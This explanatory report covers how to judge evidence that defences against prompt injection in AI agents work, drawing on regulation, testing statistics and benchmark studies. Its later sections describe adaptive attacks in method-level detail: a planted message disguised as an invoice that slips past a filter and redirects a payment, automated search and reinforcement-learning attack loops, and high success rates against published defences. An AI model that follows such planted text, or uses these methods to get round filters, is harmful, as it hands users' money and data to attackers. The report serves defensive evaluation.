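Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore calls for both controls and resilience but specifies no test, although the Act's separate rules on risk management do call for testing.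 Under Article 15's wording, an outsider who plants instructions in an email is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot they are allowed to use may not be.

Developers also lack an agreed way to measure the resilience Article 15 requires. The article directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity there, although that is the heading its provisions on adversarial inputs fall under. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and aims to help with the missing standards and measurement methods. Until those exist, developers can largely decide for themselves what evidence of resilience to offer.

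Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. A tool that scores job applicants' CVs would probably count as a stand-alone high-risk system, but the email assistant probably would not.

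**The EU AI Act, Article 55.** The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendments left that date in place, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The article does not require an independent tester, so the provider may run the tests itself. The tests concern the model and risks on the scale of a whole market or society, and the theft of one contract is not the kind of harm the article addresses. The email company may learn something from the tests about the model it has bought, but nothing about its own filter.

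The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The law therefore requires developers to carry out their written policy as well as have one. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not require such an audit.

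Cooley (2026), another law firm, reads the Act as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The text only partly supports this reading. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, assess its internal controls in detail and explain the audit's methods, but the Act does not require anyone to attack a model. It refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards, and an audit based largely on documents and interviews might satisfy the Act. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, so a developer could probably comply by describing a modest programme and following it.

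**ETSI EN 304 223**, the European standard set out in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is the most relevant of these texts to a company that buys its AI. It covers operators as well as developers, and its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies and to a UK government code of practice. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

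In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators shall test a system before they deploy it, with support from the developer, and shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. They should use independent testers with relevant skills for security testing. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Operators shall log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. An operator could therefore conform without using an outside tester and without anyone analysing the logs. The standard also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what the test before deployment must contain. It does require developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, so a test with only ordinary emails would be hard to defend, but one with a handful of old injections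 might be enough.

| Law or standard | Applies to | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Controls and resilience; the article names no test | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | An adversarial test, which the provider may run itself | Since 2 August 2025 |
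| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit of compliance and internal controls; no attack test named | From 1 January 2028 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators that adopt it | A test before deployment; independent testers recommended | Adopted December 2025 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Service companies that commission a report | An independent test of whether controls operated; criteria not specific to AI | Criteria from 2017, points of focus revised in 2022 |

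None of these texts clearly requires the email company to have an independent tester attack its filter. A vendor may instead cite ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's control overlays for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix or AIUC-1. For any such framework, the buyer should also ask whether a vendor must only have a control, must test it or must have it tested independently, and whether the test covered the product on sale or only the model inside it.

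### What checklists are good for

Much compliance work consists of checklists. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, for instance, converts the EU article into yes-or-no questions for companies. The main argument for checklists is that they take less time and skill than testing. A buyer can send the same thirty questions to six vendors and compare the answers within days, while attack-testing each product might take weeks and require skills that many companies lack.

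Checklists are also good at finding missing controls. If an assistant has no filter, one question can reveal that without the expense of hiring testers to attack it. A checklist that asks about each source separately (email bodies, attachments, shared files, calendars) will find many gaps in coverage too. For a control such as the limit on outside addresses, a "yes" and a look at the code are almost enough evidence.

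A customer learns much less from a "yes" about the injection filter. One of Fraunhofer's items is that reports of robustness tests "have been completed and recorded". A company whose system failed most of its tests could truthfully answer yes, because the reports exist. Two vendors can also give the same answer, that they have an injection filter, when one filter misses 5% of attacks and the other 60%. If customers choose products by these answers, vendors have a reason to add the cheapest thing that earns a "yes". In its summary of a draft of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST warned that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

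A buyer can keep most of the savings and avoid some of these faults by asking for results instead of confirmations. The company with the email assistant could ask when someone last attacked the vendor's injection filter, who did so, which version and paths they attacked, and how many attempts succeeded, rather than whether the vendor has a filter. These questions take no longer to send. A vendor that has never tested its filter would have to leave them blank, though it could have answered "yes" to the original question.

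## When a passed test counts as evidence

Suppose the email assistant's vendor answers those questions and reports that its injection filter passed when testers attacked it last spring. The company still has to decide how far it can rely on the filter. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within certain limits for a stated period and under stated conditions.

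The company could make a claim of this kind by stating that an outsider with modest skills and a week to practise on a copy of the assistant has less than a one-in-ten chance of getting a planted instruction past the filter. The claim would apply for the next three months, as long as nobody changes the filter's settings or the model inside it. Saying only that "the filter is secure" would not qualify. Confidence in the more specific claim is justified if it is no greater than the evidence supports. ISO/IEC/IEEE adds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need. The standard does not cover how to measure particular properties, so it does not specify how good a test has to be.

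### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for a result to support a claim. The result must agree with the claim, and it must have had a high probability of agreeing less well if the claim were false. Mayo calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed. Mayo (2004) had earlier written that a test indicates an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present, and did not detect it.

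The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. In one of Mayo's examples, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152°F, and chance variation in such an average is about one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151°F passes with a severity of 0.84, but the claim that it is above 153°F has a severity of only 0.16. Similarly, a batch of crude injections may severely test whether a filter stops such injections but barely test whether it stops a skilled attacker.

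Mayo also argues that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough. If a vendor's staff tried hard to break a filter but lacked the skill to break even a bad one, their failure is not evidence that the filter is good.

A sales demonstration is weak evidence of how well a filter works. The vendor shows an attack that succeeds with the filter off and fails with it on. This refutes the claim that the filter does nothing, but leaves open whether it misses 1% of attacks or 60%. Mayo gives a similar example, in which a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black but is poor evidence that 90% of them are white, because it hardly rules out other percentages.

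### Two tests in numbers

The value of a pass depends on how often a defective control would also pass. In a hypothetical example with two tests, one weak and one severe, a sound control passes either test 95% of the time. A defective control passes the weak test 90% of the time and the severe test 10% of the time.

If 100 controls are sound and 100 are defective, a control picked at random has a 50% chance of being sound before any test. In the weak test, 95 sound controls and 90 defective ones pass, so a control that passes has about a 51% chance of being sound (95 out of 185), and the pass should barely change what the operator believes. In the severe test, 95 sound controls and 10 defective ones pass, so a control that passes has about a 90% chance of being sound (95 out of 105).

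| Belief that the control is sound | Weak test | Severe test |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass, from even odds | 51% | 90% |
| After a fail, from even odds | 33% | 5% |
| After a pass, if only one control in ten is sound | 10% | 51% |

The last row shows how much the starting belief matters. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gives an example with 10,000 programs, 200 of them free of faults. The test gives "95% confidence", meaning that a faulty program passes only 5% of the time. All 200 fault-free programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being free of faults. Likewise, "95% confidence" in a vendor's report does not mean a 95% chance that the filter is sound.

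Mayo's severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, so her method does not use this calculation. In the invented example, a pass has a severity of 10% in the weak test and 90% in the severe one, regardless of prior belief. Bertolino and Strigini prefer probabilities because analysts can combine them with other probabilities in a risk assessment, though they concede that the hard part is estimating the starting belief. Both methods require the operator to ask how likely a defective control was to fail the test, and few vendors' reports will include that information.

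### From a pass to reliance

The reasoning from a passed test to reliance on a control has several steps:

1. The control passed its tests.
2. The attacks in the tests were at least as strong as those the operator expects.
3. The system the testers attacked is the system the operator runs.
4. The testers correctly identified which attacks succeeded.
5. The report leaves out no failed tests.
6. Therefore, the operator can rely on the control against the attackers in its threat model.

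In the vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE, an argument is sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and all the premises are true. If a premise is false, the filter may still be good, but the pass is no longer a strong reason to think so. Small doubts also add up. If the doubts are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises other than the pass itself should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe handling such doubts cautiously by estimating the chance that an assumption holds and counting the system as failing whenever it does not.

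The attacks may be too weak because the testers had less time, skill or access than a real attacker, or because they reused old attacks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, as proxies that must track success outside the original test setting. It also warns of "shortcut learning", in which a neural network relies on a coincidental pattern instead of learning the task. A filter trained on crude injections could learn only their stock phrases and still score well on a test full of them.

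Testers can partly check the strength of their attacks by running them with the filter switched off. If only 3 of 100 attacks succeed against the unprotected assistant, then no successes with the filter on is very weak evidence that the filter works. Software engineers use a finer method called seeding, in which they plant faults in a program and count how many the tests find. The equivalent here would be to weaken the filter in several ways and see whether the testers notice. Bertolino and Strigini consider seeding untrustworthy for complex software because real faults may be subtler than planted ones. Even so, a test that misses the planted weaknesses is too weak.

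The tested system can differ from the deployed one even when both have the same product name. The vendor may have tested the filter only on English emails, while the company receives mail in six languages. It may also have tested the filter with a different model behind it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even if the version and settings match, other differences will remain, such as the kind of mail the company receives.

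Scoring errors can make successful attacks look like failures. In software testing, an "oracle" is the person or program that decides whether a test run was correct. Bertolino and Strigini note that running thousands of tests requires an automated oracle, which usually checks only some of the conditions for a correct result and so accepts some wrong ones. A scorer for the email assistant might count an attack as successful only if a file leaves the company, and so miss an attack that puts false bank details in a summary. If the scorer in the invented severe test missed half of the control's failures, a defective control would pass 55% of the time instead of 10%, and a pass would raise belief that the control works from 50% to only about 64%.

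Leaving out failed tests also weakens the evidence. A vendor might run the severe test ten times and publish one pass. If the results are independent, a defective control has about a 65% chance of passing at least once, while a sound control is almost certain to. The published pass then raises belief that the control is sound to about 61%, although it looks the same as a pass from a vendor that ran the test once. Staff can cause the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by discarding failed runs as technical errors. For this reason, Mayo argues that the value of a result depends on how the testers selected it as well as on the data. Buyers should ask how many tests the vendor ran and whether it decided what to report before running the first one.

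### Three hard cases

**A supplier reports that no attack on a public list succeeded.** The supplier could have trained its filter on the list, in which case even a poor filter would be almost certain to pass. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists training against the evaluation set among the risks to the benchmark. The paper's possible countermeasures include withholding the test items, forbidding developers to train on them, and adding marked data that would reveal whether a model had trained on them.

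Passing a test on a public list of attacks is evidence that the filter stops those attacks, at least as they are worded there. This is somewhat useful because lazy attackers copy from public lists. A failure would be more informative, since a filter that fails on attacks its supplier could have looked up will probably fail on others. The buyer can make the test harder to pass by using attacks written after the supplier finished that version of the filter. Even then, a fixed list doesn't test the filter against attackers who revise their attacks. Nasr and colleagues used such revisions to break defences that had looked strong in their original tests.

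Suppose a red team finds three holes in a filter and the vendor repairs all of them. The findings show that the testers were able to break the filter, which is more than many reports establish. But the filter they tested failed, and nobody has tested the repaired one. For software that must be highly reliable, Bertolino and Strigini say that testing should restart from scratch after each fix, so only a session that begins after the last change and finds nothing can justify release.

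Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In their data from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from about 289 units of running time after 40 failures to about 1,054 after 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly matter in ordinary software, but an attacker who finds a rare weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

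The vendor's repair may also block only the three wordings in the red team's report, or it may open a new hole. Bertolino and Strigini add that repairs make the same tests less able to find the remaining faults, because the faults those tests find most easily are gone. They recommend changing the kind of test. The company should therefore ask for a new attack on the repaired filter, using methods the red team has not tried. Until then, it has little evidence about how many holes the filter has now.

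**A year passes without a known incident, but detection is weak.** Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a period without failures implies for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. If the system has run for time *t*₀ without a failure, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore one half, and the chance of ten more is about 9%.

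Even this modest conclusion assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the observer sees every failure. Neither assumption suits the email assistant, because attackers improve and a successful theft may look like ordinary correspondence. To use invented figures, if the company had a one-in-five chance of noticing each theft and attackers stole five contracts during the year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing none. A year with no noticed thefts would therefore be weak evidence against five thefts and almost no evidence against one.

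The company can test its monitoring by having staff stage harmless mock thefts and counting how many it detects. If it detects nearly all of them, later months with no detected thefts will be better evidence that thefts of that kind are not happening. They will still not show that the filter is preventing thefts, since there may have been no attacks.

### Can testing ever show that a control works?

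The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. If he was right, no number of failed attacks could justify relying on a filter. This objection is especially strong for language models, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited and an attacker needs only one that works.

Littlewood and Strigini quantify the objection. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of seeing another billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that figure before the test begins.

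Other kinds of evidence provide only limited help. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, the same sort of calculation gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed in the next, so a vendor with five good products has about an 86% chance of success with the sixth. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of two independently written programs to find the chance that both will fail, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

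These limits may be too generous for security, because the calculations assume that the test inputs are representative of real use. Testers can try to ensure this for an aircraft's control software, but not for a system whose attacker picks whichever input works.

The objection is right about unlimited claims, because no test can establish that an injection filter will stop every attack. But Dijkstra allowed exceptions, according to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. Part of the assistant's limit on outside addresses comes close to this, because staff can check every entry on the approved list.

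Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Whether an engineer can support a claim depends on the claim itself, the confidence required, the system and the available evidence. By 2011, faster computers had made very long tests more feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. They also criticise certification schemes that respond to the difficulty by checking only for good practice, because good practice does not guarantee a reliable system.

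The claim about an outsider with a week to practise is modest enough to test. The company, or more realistically the vendor, could hire 20 testers with the skills described in the threat model, give each a copy of the assistant and a week, and see whether any of them gets an instruction past the filter. If each tester had at least a one in ten chance of success and they worked independently, all 20 would fail at most about 12% of the time. If none succeeded, that would therefore be fairly severe evidence for the claim, provided the four premises also held. It would not cover an attacker who had six months or was much more skilled.

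Such a test is expensive, and a one-in-ten chance of failure is still high for a confidential contract. The company can instead rely less on the filter. Littlewood and Strigini describe this approach in the British nuclear industry. Under its guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms. The email assistant's limit on outside addresses is a separate mechanism against theft, but only the filter guards against false bank details, so the company needs much stronger evidence before it relies on the filter for those.

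## Fixed attack sets and attacks adapted to the control

Most published figures for injection filters come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the control. These tests require few resources, and anyone can repeat them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the input against the control under test, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. Several teams have run both kinds of test on the same controls, and many controls that stopped nearly every attack on the fixed list failed against adaptive attacks.

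### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings for an agent: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each has its own simulated tools, so a hijacked agent sends no real money. As CAISI explains, each scenario combines a user task and an injection task. The user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as a payment to the attacker's account, and the benchmark places instructions for it in data that the agent will read as it works.

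After each run, a program checks whether the agent carried out the injection task, which counts as a successful attack. It also checks whether the agent completed the user task, because an agent that never did anything could never be hijacked. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks in the bank setting, which make 144 cases.

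A template supplies the wording of the attack. Ma and colleagues' static attack uses a template in which the planted text is written as an important message from the user, with a request that the agent do the attacker's task first. This wording stays the same whatever defence the agent has.

### What a fixed list is good for

A fixed list works well as a regression check, a test of whether a change has broken something that used to work. If the email assistant's filter stopped 95 of 100 listed attacks before an update and 70 after it, the company should investigate. Staff can run this check the night of the update without any skill in attacking AI systems.

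Static tests also allow comparisons between products, provided that the tester measures the unprotected agent too. Ma and colleagues built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against it in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any filter in front of that model would have scored almost perfectly.

The test cases must also match. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's bank scenarios, which they considered less realistic, and Ma and colleagues left out its workspace scenarios, where agents in early trials completed neither task in about 53% of cases. Two rates reported on AgentDojo may therefore share few scenarios.

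A static test can confirm that a filter stops crude attacks, and it can show that a filter interferes too much with legitimate work. When Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. A buyer could reject PIGuard on that figure alone, before paying anyone to attack it.

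Someone has to maintain a fixed attack set, though. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's files to a stranger. The agent often complied with the new tasks, which could not be seen from its score on the original ones.

### Why a good score overstates protection

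Developers train filters and models on published attacks and often test them on similar ones. At least three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues examined were classifiers trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. The researchers also found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Real attackers also reword their inputs when an attack fails. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a banking agent to pay a December bill. In the static version, the text planted in the bill is an instruction to the AI assistant to make a transfer. The filter, PIGuard, scores each sentence and removes almost all of the planted text, which leaves the agent with nothing to act on. In the adapted version, the planted text resembles an ordinary invoice, with an account number, an amount due and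 a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard removes nothing, because no sentence reads like an order to an AI system, and the agent pays the attacker. A filter with the same weakness would not protect the email assistant's users from false bank details.

Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on static attacks and new ones from an automated attacker. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had concentrated on two templates that worked, so the model learned to resist little beyond those two.

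### The precedent in image classifiers

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences with good results against fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen more defences in 2020. Ma and colleagues point out that the designers of those thirteen had already run adaptive attacks on their own defences, so those attacks must have been too weak.

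Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that research on language models has repeated the mistake. They describe one kind of training that did make image classifiers more robust. Developers generated fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, instead of preparing a stock of attacks beforehand. Even then, the benefit was clear only for the kinds of attack used in training.

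Attacks on images are easier to automate than attacks on text. A program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel will affect the classifier, then make the most promising changes. Words can't be adjusted so finely, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. One well-known method modeled on the image attacks uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to write a string of about 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

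### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, tries them on the defended system and scores the results, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing the next batch. They group the attacks into four families by how the attacker carries out these steps:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate which tokens to change, which usually requires access to the inside of the model.
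- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and receives rewards for those that work, so its parameters change as it learns what succeeds.
- Search attacks keep a pool of the best inputs so far and have a language model vary and combine them.
- People write and revise attacks themselves.

Scores show the attacker which failed attempts came closest to succeeding. If it learns only that every attempt failed, it can do little more than guess. In the team's search attack, a second language model therefore reads the target's response and rates each attempt from 1 to 10. But an automated attacker can exploit a badly designed score. In one experiment, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it and earned a high score without revealing anything useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful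 attacks by hand.

In CAISI's experiment, published in January 2025, people ran the loop. The agent used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 that resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against it using a random subset of the workspace's user tasks, then measured success on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%.

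The results on the held-back tasks show that the red teamers had found a general weakness in the agent, not a trick that worked on a few requests. Their new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not used to develop them. An attacker may therefore not need to know what a particular employee will ask an assistant to do.

### Twelve defences tested again

The broadest evidence comes from the October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three rely on prompts, three on training and four on filters. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on information hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret phrase while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the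 agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text.

| Defence | Type | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
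| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden information | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden information | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The two figures for MELON show how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The search found some successful inputs by luck without that knowledge, but once it had the knowledge, it soon found inputs that behaved differently in MELON's second run.

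The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. The results also depend on the underlying model. The filter rates in the table are for agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of cases against PIGuard and 56% against Model Armor. The researchers believe a larger budget would have raised these figures, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

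GPT-5 Mini's static score was also misleading. With no added defence, the model resisted every static attack, but the search still succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text, lowered the search's success rate to 47%. This drop fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that prompt defences add no robustness, although the success rate varied a lot between runs.

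### People against the search program

The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote planted text for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was active. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with their search program in 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries in each. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

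This comparison favours the crowd, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, which beat the other two. A company that hires one tester should therefore not expect the crowd's results, and a company that runs only an automated attack may miss weaknesses that a person would find.

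Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Against one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, or participants may have learned more by the time they reached the defended one. These explanations are more likely than the filter having helped the attackers.

### Attackers with a small budget

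Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker attacker. Their program, AutoDojo, has no information about which defence the agent has and no access to the agent's reasoning or the filter's scores. It receives only the number of times each planted text succeeded across a set of user requests. A language model analyses the best attempts so far, suggests why others failed and writes a new one. The program repeats this six times for each target.

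Ma and colleagues tried it on ten defences and five models. The results for an agent using DeepSeek-v4-Flash include these:

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success | AutoDojo success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Spotlighting | 75.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| PIGuard | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
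| DRIFT | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

A buyer with only the static results would probably choose DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions from text. In those tests, it cut the attack success rate to about a tenth of the undefended rate without noticeably blocking legitimate work. But under AutoDojo's attacks, the agent was hardly safer with DataFilter than without it.

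AutoDojo's rate is sometimes lower than the static one, as in the first two rows. This is partly because AutoDojo must return a newly written attack even when the old one works better, a rule meant to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best on each target, and so would succeed at least as often as either rate indicates. The drop occurs mostly where the defence is weak, because blunt commands already work there and subtler text can be less effective at steering the agent. A tester should therefore include the old attacks in every adaptive test and count a case as broken if any attack succeeds.

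The effect varies widely between models. PIGuard's rate rose from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but only to 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is hard to hijack even without a defence. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and treat only large differences as findings.

Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the whole action, and in 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the email company still has reason to test requests such as "deal with these messages" separately from requests such as "summarise this message".

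More information did not always help the attacker. When the researchers gave AutoDojo PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. AutoDojo began to write text that passed PIGuard but no longer got the agent to follow it. A test described as adaptive may therefore still have used a weak attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which adapts two older jailbreak methods to AgentDojo, describes research on automated injection attacks as underdeveloped.

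### A defence trained to check the user's task

He and colleagues used their findings about narrow training to build a defence, RETA. It trains a model to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request, which an outside attacker cannot change. An automated attacker generates the training attacks and earns extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already used.

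The researchers tested RETA on two small models with 420 static cases and six adaptive attacks. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, the researchers ran them on only 40 cases, ten from each AgentDojo setting. They chose cases in which a static attack had worked on the undefended model, and preferred those in which the agent had also completed the user's task. The adaptive attacks succeeded on average in 2.92% of runs on one model and 3.75% on the other, which amounts to 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs per model.

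An average over six attacks can understate the risk, because a real attacker needs only one that works. On the first model, the most effective attack succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases. If no two attacks succeeded in the same case, the six together succeeded in 7 of the 40, or 17.5%.

The attacks were also fairly weak. On the second model, they succeeded in only 14.2% of runs with no defence, even though the researchers had selected vulnerable cases. Against MetaSecAlign, they had success rates of 12.5% and 5.0% in the same tests, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues obtained. Nasr and colleagues attacked a much larger model and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, while He and colleagues' closest equivalent attack had 200. On its own, that attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 25% and 20% of cases, which accounts for part of the gap.

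RETA's results are promising, but they come from its designers and cover only 40 cases. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly described the planted request as untrusted but still carried it out. In others, it rejected data the user had asked it to use, which blocked the attack but also abandoned the user's task.

### Defences that have held up so far

The two defences that did best in the AutoDojo tests, CaMeL and ROPE, check where the details of an action came from instead of trying to recognise an injection. CaMeL uses one language model to write a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted data but cannot use any tools, and ordinary rules check the source of each action's details. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a detail such as the payee's account comes from outside data rather than from the user. Rewording the planted text gains the attacker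 little because it does not change where a value came from.

Ma and colleagues report that AutoDojo succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases on five models. But CaMeL also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70% to 40%. Ma and colleagues also cite tests on a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no legitimate tasks.

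ROPE reduced task completion less, from 77% to 67% on GPT-5.4-mini, and AutoDojo succeeded against it in 1.8% of cases. But four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Two of those four also helped build PIGuard, which did badly, so the results did not favor all of the authors' own work.

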